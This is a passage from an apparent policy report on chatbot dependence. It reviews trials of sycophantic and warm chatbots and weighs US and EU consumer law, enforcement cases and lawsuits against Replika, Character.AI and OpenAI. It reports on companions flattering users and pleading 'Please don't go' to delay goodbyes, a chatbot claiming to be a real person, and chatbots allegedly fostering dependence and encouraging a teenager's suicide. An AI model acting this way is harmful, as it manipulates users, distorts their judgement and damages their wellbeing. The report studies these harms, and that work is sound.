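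The effect on judgement is hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot was hostile. Some of the one-point gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than praise making them surer. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports the same general result.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using a neutral chatbot whose replies passed through a second step that removed any validating language. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results can be right,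 but they leave real doubt about how much flattery distorts judgement compared with a neutral answer.

The same team then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for advice, though on average they still favoured people. They spent as much time with others and felt no better or worse in general. The researchers think an effortlessly understanding chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

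The differences are small, and the researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was acting unwisely, so that flattery would be likely to matter. But the study was a randomised comparison of designs, including a sensible alternative, and it found some harm. It also found no sign that users would correct the problem themselves. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it made them feel understood and was easy to talk to.

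### Taking advice and losing skills

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. The trial's other main finding, as stated in its title, was that the advice "does not improve their well-being".

People who check advice before following it are not overrelying on it. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. So users do some checking, at least when the faults are visible. Flattery may weaken this checking. In the three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the neutral one, although both chatbots used the same underlying model.

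The evidence on lost skill is less developed. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that links chatbot use to weaker understanding and learning, and two 2025 studies that link it to less critical thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Bo and others (2026) showing that sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks. The work by Bo and others comes closer to testing the effect of design, since it concerns how the model behaves and not just the fact that people use it.

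Skill loss is difficult to study because AI hides it. A junior analyst who has stopped learning to build spreadsheets will still produce good ones as long as a chatbot is available. The clearest test would be to take AI away from people after months of use and compare their unaided work with that of similar people who had never relied on it. The trial that blocked AI for two weeks offers a hint. Two weeks after it ended, the group that had abstained longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others, by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. But Zhao and colleagues measured how capable people felt, which may have little to do with their actual ability.

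### What users say about their own dependence

Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but these people did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires.

The mismatch seems to come from the questions in the questionnaires. Many questionnaires adapt ideas from clinical work on addiction, while the young adults had in mind constant use, the pull of efficiency, and handing over tasks they could have done themselves. They described losing abilities and feeling inadequate. Even those who called themselves dependent rated managing their emotions as a minor motive, typically 2 on a five-point scale. Their descriptions are much closer to overreliance than to emotional dependence.

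Milton and colleagues drew questions from the same two scales that Fang and colleagues used in the MIT trial to measure dependence and problematic use. After a week of the trial, the average scores were 1.45 and 1.20, close to the minimum of 1. Some participants may have depended on ChatGPT in ways the questions didn't cover.

The Reddit users whom Shen and colleagues studied had a more severe problem. They described chatbot use that interfered with the rest of their lives, and relapses after they tried to stop, both standard components of behavioural addiction. Different things seemed to help different people. For instance, replacing the chatbot with another activity looked more promising for those absorbed in role-play. The paper also acknowledges critics who say there is too little evidence of real impairment to speak of chatbot addiction.

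Both studies are limited by their samples and their reliance on self-report. The young adults came from an online research panel and a newsletter for interns, and people who post about addiction are not typical users. People may call themselves addicted when they only use ChatGPT a lot, or see no problem even after losing touch with their friends. Their accounts of how much they use AI can also be unreliable. In the two-week abstinence trial, participants who had given up AI later said they were using it much less than the other group, but ChatGPT records from those who shared them showed no significant difference.

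Self-reports are still hard to replace, because dependence partly consists of wanting to stop and failing, and usage logs don't record what a person wanted. Self-reports are good evidence that some people experience chatbot use as a loss of control, but they don't reliably show how many do or what caused it.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the findings conflict because the studies tested different doses. Five minutes a day with an assigned topic is a different experience from an open-ended relationship. The degree of warmth also matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was highest when the chatbot was moderately warm. Warmth could therefore appear to increase attachment in a study that compared a cold chatbot with a moderately warm one, and to reduce it in a study that compared a moderately warm chatbot with an extremely warm one.

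The trials are also short, with most lasting three or four weeks, and the companion study that covered a year was observational. If chatbots do harm by slowly displacing friendships, a month may be too short for the harm to show. That would fit the finding that people who had used ChatGPT longer gained more from stopping. But people also get used to chatbots and lose interest, so a longer trial might equally find that early attachment fades.

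Many of the models were old when the results appeared. The MIT trial and the sycophancy experiments used the now-retired GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used a 2024 model much weaker than today's. Newer models may be more appealing companions, or their developers may have trained out some of the flattery. Zhao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by studying the assistants people were using in mid-2026.

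Prior vulnerability matters for emotional dependence but perhaps not for the effects of flattery. In the MIT trial, people who had used companion apps before were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT at the end. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed the effects of flattery, and in the three-week trial people with weak social networks were no more susceptible to it than others. Protecting only vulnerable users might help with emotional dependence but do little about bad advice.

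Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a friendlier design lowered the emotional health of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged. On an app with 20 million users, it would harm 200,000 people, but the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for even the trial by Kirk and colleagues to detect. Trials of this size are even less able to detect harms as rare as the deaths alleged in lawsuits, and researchers have a duty to step in if a participant is in danger.

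The claim about heavy users has the firmest support of the three, with the same pattern in the MIT trial and among Character.AI users, but it doesn't establish what a regulator should change. The claim that use causes harm rests mainly on one good trial, which found a small increase in loneliness from mostly practical use. The claim about design holds for some outcomes. Randomised trials show that relationship-seeking chatbots make people more attached, and that flattering ones make people more inclined to turn to them for advice and slightly less satisfied with other people. The trials have not shown that either design damages the average user's mental health within a month, and none has yet followed the people most likely to be badly harmed for long enough to find out whether it damages theirs.

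## Whether general consumer law can reach these designs

Consumer law can punish a seller without proof that anyone's health suffered. A company that lies about its product or charges people without their consent breaks the law even if most of its customers are satisfied. Some officials therefore think existing laws can deal with chatbots that make people dependent, if they are enforced. Lina Khan took this view in 2023 as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

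Laws against unfair and deceptive selling are deliberately general so that they can cover tricks no legislator has thought of, whereas a law against a named feature goes out of date once companies replace it. But general laws work slowly, usually against one company at a time. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that meaningful reform of social media needs binding rules. Regulators have applied general laws to games, subscriptions, dating apps and social media, and the results give some idea of what the same laws could do about chatbots.

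### The American tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main federal consumer protection law, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice breaks the law if it is either unfair or deceptive.

Under the FTC's 1983 test for deception, a claim, omission or other practice must be likely to mislead people who are behaving reasonably, and it must matter to their choices about the product. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or people with an illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

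An unfair practice need not involve anything false. Under a definition that Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss can count if it falls on many people. The FTC said in a 1980 policy statement that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

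The available penalties also affect which cases are worth bringing. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of winning refunds in court. It can still seek penalties under narrower federal laws, such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers online subscriptions, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers the collection of children's data. Neither law deals with keeping someone in a conversation. State attorneys general also enforce their states' consumer laws, many of which set a penalty for each violation.

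### "Please don't go" under American law

Suppose a 40-year-old woman talks to an AI companion most evenings. One night she types that she is logging off, the companion replies "Please don't go", and she stays a little longer.

To call this deceptive, the FTC would have to identify something misleading, such as the plea's implication that somebody will miss her. But a reasonable adult who picked the character from a menu knows it is software and may take the plea as part of the fiction. The case would be stronger if the companion also claimed to be a real person. It would also be stronger if the company marketed the companion to twelve-year-olds, because the FTC would then judge the plea by how a reasonable twelve-year-old would understand it.

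The FTC may find it easier to challenge the company's advertising. If the company promises a companion that respects the user's time, while its staff choose whichever version delays goodbyes the longest, the promise is an ordinary false claim. The FTC could prove the claim false from the company's own documents without deciding whether the plea itself misled anyone.

The unfairness test is harder to meet, mainly because of its first condition. In the farewell experiments, a companion's claim that it would suffer kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Repeated every night, that adds up to about 2.6 hours a year for each user, or 2.6 million hours across a million users. Courts have sometimes counted lost time as an injury. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court took account of the time and trouble people spent recovering money after fraudulent cheques drew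 on their accounts. But those people had also lost money and had not wanted to spend the time, whereas the woman may have enjoyed the extra time with her companion. The FTC would do better to argue that months of such pleas made her lose sleep and friendships, though no trial has yet tested whether they have that effect.

On the second condition, the company would point out that she can close the app. The FTC could reply that a dependent user finds this hard, and that many people don't notice mild manipulation. The FTC would need evidence about this app's users, since most people in the farewell experiments left within a minute or two.

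The third condition favours the FTC. The company would cite the comfort its companion gives users, but the FTC would object only to the plea, which Flourish's app doesn't use.

### The same reply under European law

The general test in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans a practice that falls short of professional diligence (the care and honesty expected of a trader) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice does this if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The directive does not require proof of injury.

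The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. On that reading, staying in a chat instead of logging off would be one too. However, the guidance does not bind courts, and a company could argue that a subscriber who stays longer has not bought anything.

The directive also bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair people's freedom of choice, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, a court looks at factors such as its timing and persistence, any threatening or abusive language, and whether the trader put up unreasonable barriers to ending a contract. It also considers whether the trader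 knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the person's judgement.

A single "please don't go" would probably not meet this test. The case would be stronger if the companion pleaded every night, or if the woman had told it that her husband had died and it brought up his death whenever she tried to leave. In the second example, a court would have to decide whether the company "knows" something that only its software has stored. The case would be stronger still if she were trying to cancel her subscription, because the plea would then hinder her from exercising a contractual right.

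Some practices on the directive's blacklist are unfair in all circumstances, and two of them resemble a companion's plea. A trader may not tell people that its job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy, or give the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract. The first rule addresses guilt and the second confinement, but both concern making a sale, so it would be a stretch to apply either to a character that says it will be lonely.

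When a practice affects a clearly identifiable group of vulnerable people in a way the trader could foresee, a court judges it from the standpoint of an average member of that group. The directive currently describes these people by their "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That wording covers children and probably people with depression, but it less clearly covers people who are lonely or grieving. The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would widen it.

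The woman therefore has a better argument in Europe than in the United States, because a European authority could focus on the pressure and wouldn't have to show that she was worse off. But in both places the case would depend on facts beyond the plea itself, such as whether it was repeated, her circumstances or what the company had promised.

### The main cases

The table covers the largest recent cases about digital products that take money from people or hold their attention. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which appears in three rows, is a separate EU law that requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

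| Case | Conduct at issue | Legal basis | Sum | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Epic Games, 2022 | Accidental purchases, children's data, open chat with strangers | Unfairness, COPPA | $520 million | Consent before charging; chat off by default for minors |
| FTC and Match, 2025 | Misleading guarantee, difficult cancellation | Section 5, ROSCA | $14 million | Clearer terms, simple cancellation |
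| FTC and Amazon, 2025 | Unwanted Prime subscriptions, difficult cancellation | Section 5, ROSCA | $2.5 billion | Clear button to decline, simple cancellation |
| EU and TikTok Lite, 2024 | Rewards for watching videos | DSA | None | Rewards withdrawn from the EU |
| EU and TikTok's addictive design, February 2026 | Infinite scroll, autoplay, personalised feed | DSA | None yet | None yet |
| EU and TikTok's "rabbit holes", November 2026 | Repeated recommendation of distressing videos | DSA | None yet | None yet |
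| New Mexico and Meta, 2026 | Harm to children, concealment of risks | State consumer law, public nuisance | $942 million | Monthly time limit for minors, warnings |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, 2026 | Addictive design | Personal injury law | $6 million | None |
| US states and Meta, 2026 | Addictive features, misleading safety claims, children's data | State consumer laws, COPPA | Up to $17.1 billion | Daily time limit, pauses and night block for minors |

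### Money taken and cancellation blocked

Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, placed its buttons so confusingly that players could buy an item with a single press while waking the game from sleep mode or waiting for it to load. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed the charges with their card companies. The FTC called both practices unfair, and Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The case fits the unfairness test easily because each player lost a specific amount of money and could not avoid a charge that came without warning.

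The other $275 million was a penalty for collecting children's data. In the same case, the FTC made the bolder claim that Epic's default settings were unfair because they exposed children and teenagers to live chat with strangers, some of whom bullied or harassed them. Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for minors. The FTC can therefore bring an unfairness claim against a design that causes psychological harm, at least when the users are young and the harm is obvious.

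In the Amazon case, the FTC alleged that the company had signed people up for Prime, its delivery and video subscription, without their informed consent and then made it difficult to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", which took people through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

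The closest parallel to AI companions is the FTC's case against Match, which runs dating sites. To encourage non-paying users to subscribe, Match told them that somebody was interested in them, even when it had already flagged the sender as a likely fraudster. Chen and Hiniker cite the resulting FTC order as a precedent for regulating products that make money from people's desire for relationships. But in 2022 a federal judge dismissed the most troubling claims, those about fake admirers, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. The $14 million settlement covered only the remaining claims, about a misleading guarantee, locked accounts and difficult cancellation. An AI companion's maker would find the Section 230 defence harder to use, since its own software writes the messages.

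The FTC also tried to replace some of these individual cases with a general rule. Its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. In July 2025, days before the rule's main provisions were due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis required for any rule costing the economy more than $100 million a year. The court did not decide that such a rule would be unlawful. Two months later, the FTC won its settlement from Amazon under existing laws.

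### TikTok in the European Union

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The European Commission opened a case within weeks because TikTok had not assessed the risks, including addiction, before launching the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It promised to withdraw them from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August, 105 days after opening the case.

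The case against TikTok's main app has been much slower. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and published its preliminary findings on addictive design two years later. It found that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps offering new videos, could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*). The Commission suggested that TikTok change the app's design. It can fine TikTok up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

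The European Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on what it calls the "rabbit hole" effect. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a person watches one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, a Commission official said the investigation addressed "a business model" built mainly on engagement. TikTok can still contest these findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

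All of these cases rest on the DSA, not on the consumer directive. The DSA lets the Commission fault a platform for assessing a risk badly, without proving that any practice distorted anyone's decision. The cases are therefore evidence for a law that puts duties on large platforms, but they are little evidence of how far ordinary consumer law would reach.

### Meta in the American courts

The American social media cases tested consumer law more directly. New Mexico sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under the state's Unfair Practices Act. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting them on its services. The penalty was $375 million. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) explains that this was the legal maximum of $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations.

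Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second claim, that Meta had created a public nuisance. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots, display warnings and hide "like" counts on minors' accounts by default. The measures last five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Meta said it would appeal.

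But Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithm. The judge reasoned that other social media companies use these features too, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. This reasoning is a serious problem for case-by-case enforcement, because if courts follow it, a harmful feature becomes harder to ban as more companies adopt it.

A young woman who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child won a $6 million verdict in Los Angeles on 25 March. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A second Los Angeles case reached jury selection in October. Meta settled that case, leaving Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant,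 according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

These are personal injury cases, in which one person has to prove harm to win compensation, so they are a poor model for most chatbot users. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns against celebrating the verdicts. One common objection is that courts cannot cleanly separate design from content, because nobody would keep watching an endless feed of dull videos. Biedscheid disagreed and rejected Meta's Section 230 defence, reasoning that New Mexico's claim was about the platforms' design.

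The largest case, against Meta, ended in a settlement. A group of 29 states accused the company in federal court of breaking COPPA. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first to try claims under their own consumer laws. Less than ten days into the trial, on 26 August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026), the claims were that Meta had designed Instagram with addictive features, knowingly exposed young users to serious mental harm and misled the public about safety.

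For five years, Meta must limit minors to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of use. It must also block them from midnight to 6 a.m., silence notifications during school hours and check ages more reliably. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised, but the agreement does not cover infinite scroll (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

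The settlement also tries to solve the problem that troubled Biedscheid. Meta guaranteed $12 billion. It will owe roughly $5 billion more, and must accept tighter limits, if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on similar obligations. Meta (2026) publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though their agreement could cost it those billions. It may have partly wanted good publicity. But it also argued that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day, which suggests that it would rather pay more than be the only company with a time limit.

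### Whether money is easier to reach than time

The cases suggest that regulators succeed more readily when a company takes people's money or blocks cancellation than when it takes their time or encourages attachment. An unwanted subscription is easier to act against because its cost appears on a bank statement, the customer never agreed to it, and a court can order the company to add a cancel button. Someone who spends three hours on an app has usually chosen to, and a court would have to decide how much time is too much before it could order a remedy.

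The settlement amounts don't fit this pattern, because Meta's case, by far the most expensive in the record, was partly about users' time. Amazon's and Match's settlements each came to about 0.4% of the company's 2024 revenue. Meta's guaranteed $12 billion is about 6% of its 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gives as $201 billion.

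The states also accused Meta of misleading the public and collecting children's data, and the New Mexico jury also heard about sexual exploitation, so nobody can tell how much either company or jury would have set aside for addictive design alone. Both cases also sought to protect minors, for whom the argument that users chose to stay is weakest. The attorneys general began investigating in 2021 and took five years to get this far.

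TikTok Lite is the clearest exception, because within months the Commission got TikTok to remove a feature that held adults' attention. But the feature, which paid people to watch, was new, and TikTok could give it up with little loss. It also looks more like a sales promotion than an ordinary feed does. When the Commission turned to the feed itself, on which TikTok's business depends, the case moved at the usual slower pace.

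Courts and regulators can now make companies pay for holding children's attention, but they have rarely made them stop. When a case is about a design that took consumers' money, the company has to fix that design. Meta's feed, however, still works as it did before the cases against the company, although minors get less of it. None of the American cases changed how a company holds adults' attention.

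Consumer law is also especially hard to apply to chatbots because it usually examines one practice at a time. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each design feature on its own will be weaker, because the combination is what matters for children. A chatbot's "Please don't go" looks trivial in isolation. It may do more harm in an app that also remembers the user's divorce, flatters him and charges for messages after the fiftieth, but a regulator would have to build a case about all of these features together.

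For companion apps, this record suggests that general consumer law can deal with false promises, unauthorised charges and obstructed cancellation, and increasingly with designs aimed at children. An adult who gets pleading messages from her companion app each night, but can cancel at any time, has little legal recourse in the United States and an arguable but unproven case in Europe.

### Whether the changes altered what people did

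Removing obstacles to cancellation probably changes behaviour, judging by what happened when Amazon added them. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported in 2022 that Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. In the earlier example of a $20 subscription that costs $8 to serve, a 14% fall in cancellations would cut monthly churn from 5% to 4.3% and raise a subscriber's value from $240 to about $279. An order to remove the obstacles should eliminate most of that gain.

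Time limits have worked less well. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could get past by entering a passcode. Internal documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company show that average use in its tests fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In February 2026 the Commission found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss.

Limits that users can't dismiss may work better, but governments that tried them on video games had little success. In 2019, China began restricting minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of playing time and found no evidence that heavy play declined afterwards, though their data did not separate minors from adults. For about a decade, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as Meta's night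 block. Choi and colleagues (2018) found that the effect on teenagers' internet use was too small to matter in practice. Children could borrow an adult's account or do something else online, and Instagram's users can do the same.

The American limits may also be too high to affect most teenagers. New Mexico's 90 hours a month is three hours a day, while American teenagers averaged just under one hour a day on Instagram in a 2023 Gallup survey. The limit therefore mainly affects the heaviest users. That may be sensible if they are the ones being harmed, but they also have the most reason to try to get around it.

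Nobody yet knows what effect the Meta settlement will have. An independent auditor will examine Meta's systems and raw data to judge whether the measures work. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see the results.

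## Enforcement and lawsuits against chatbot companies

Regulators, state officials and families have accused chatbot companies of making users dependent, but no authority is known to have won a case on that ground. Most cases have rested on something easier to prove, such as a missing age check, or on a death in which dependence was one alleged factor.

| Action | Claim about dependence | Legal ground | Result | Change to the product |
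|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Replika, 2023–2025 | Risk to children and emotionally fragile people | Data protection | Block, then €5 million fine | Age checks |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika, 2025 | Design encourages emotional dependence | Deception, unfairness | No case known | None known |
| FTC orders to seven companies, 2025 | Question about earning money from engagement | Power to study markets | Report expected in 2027 | None required |
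| Families and Character.AI, from 2024 | Attachment led to self-harm and death | Product defects, negligence, consumer law | Several suits settled | No open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Families and OpenAI, from 2025 | Psychological dependence led to death | Product defects, negligence, consumer law | No verdict known | Parental controls |
| Kentucky and Character.AI, 2026 | Engagement put before children's wellbeing | State consumer and privacy law | No judgment known | None known |

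### Italy's case against Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not check their age or block users who said they were children.

Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve people's mood, and the Garante thought this increased the risk to children and to people in a fragile state. But the legal breaches it identified were about data. Luka had not told users clearly what it did with their information. It also could not rely on a contract to justify using a child's data, because Italian law does not let children make such contracts.

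The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, on similar grounds. It found that at the time of the block, Luka had no proper legal basis for processing data, an inadequate privacy notice, and no way of checking ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had added age checks by the time of the fine, but the Garante still considered them deficient.

Replika removed erotic role-play, the change that users mourned, in the same month as the block. The timing suggests a connection, but the Garante had not ordered the removal. Neither decision addressed how Replika treats adults who want to leave. In the farewell experiments published in August 2025, nearly a third of Replika's replies still pressed the user to stay.

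### The FTC's study

Three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika in January 2025. They alleged that Luka, the company that makes Replika, advertised the app with unsupported health claims and invented testimonials. They also alleged that the app encouraged emotional dependence, and that its companions suggested a paid upgrade at emotionally or sexually charged moments. If the FTC could prove this last allegation, it would have a better case than one about the time users lost to the app, because the pressure led to a purchase. But anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it.

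That September the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Luka was not included. The FTC asked how the companies "monetize user engagement", how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

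The answers could show what outsiders can only infer, such as whether a company measured how its revenue changed when its chatbot discouraged users from leaving. In the orders, the commissioners don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They voted 3-0 to issue them under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

The study also concentrates on children and teenagers. In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) asked the FTC to widen it. They pointed out that the orders ask for information by age group but put everyone aged 25 or over in one group, so the results would not distinguish older adults from younger ones. Their letter described a 76-year-old man, impaired by a stroke, who suffered fatal injuries on his way to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was a real person.

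FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that such a study usually takes about five years, but that he expected to publish this one sometime in 2027. He did not want to bring cases before then, saying "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He said the agency would first learn how chatbots work and what consumers expect of them, and then apply existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising.

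The FTC's caution means that the products will have changed again by the time it acts, and it makes a case about dependence less likely. Under Ferguson, the agency's AI cases have mostly concerned false claims, such as DoNotPay's promise of a "robot lawyer". In December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that people had used to produce fake reviews, because it thought the original complaint burdened innovation. Ferguson told MLex that the companies' answers would help the FTC judge whether their claims about their products are false. A case based on false claims would be unlikely to reach a company that never promised to let users leave easily.

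### Chatbots as defective products

Families have done more than regulators to bring the issue of dependence to court. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida that October. She included Google because Character.AI's founders had begun their work on chatbots there, and Google had later rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

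The main legal theory was that Character.AI is a defective product. A company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it was careful. A design may be defective if a safer one was feasible, or if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. A seller may also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger.

Product liability law is hard to apply to software whose output is words, because American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified with a reference book. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the information in the book.

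In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, but not so far as they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction works well for an age check but less well for a companion that says it will be lonely without the user, because that design consists of words. A court would have to decide whether such a reply is a fault in the product or an idea its character expressed.

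Families must also prove that the design caused the injury. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent described a son who, after months on Character.AI, stopped eating and bathing, withdrew from the family and cut his arm. When the parent took his phone to look for an explanation, he attacked and bit the parent. The company could ask what else was happening in his life. The parent also alleged that chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation, and a jury might attribute his injuries to that rather than to dependence.

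The families argue that a chatbot's design made a child dependent and that the dependence led to self-harm or death. They seek compensation for the self-harm or death, so dependence plays a limited part even in a successful case.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers its characters' output as it covers films and video games. Most of Garcia's case might have failed if the court had accepted this argument. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

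The company asked to appeal immediately, arguing that the ruling could limit millions of Americans' access to information (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025). The argument has some merit, because if chatbot output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss a subject it disliked. People who wanted to hear about that subject would lose access to information, even though no person wrote it. But protecting the output doesn't require protecting every way of selling it. A company's decision to reward a model for delaying goodbyes looks more like a product design choice than an opinion.

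The parties in Garcia's case settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, so other chatbot companies can make the same argument.

### The settlements and the cases against OpenAI

Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records three suits besides Garcia's, filed in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, in which families blamed Character.AI and Google for harm to their children. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others without disclosing the terms. Settling spared the families a trial, but no jury decided whether the design was defective, and the public did not see the companies' internal documents tested in court.

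The suits against OpenAI focus more on dependence. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents claim that his conversations with GPT-4o led to a harmful psychological dependence and that the chatbot encouraged his suicide (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). They blame design choices such as stored memories, flattery and humanlike empathy, and their claims rest on product liability, negligence and California's law against unfair business practices.

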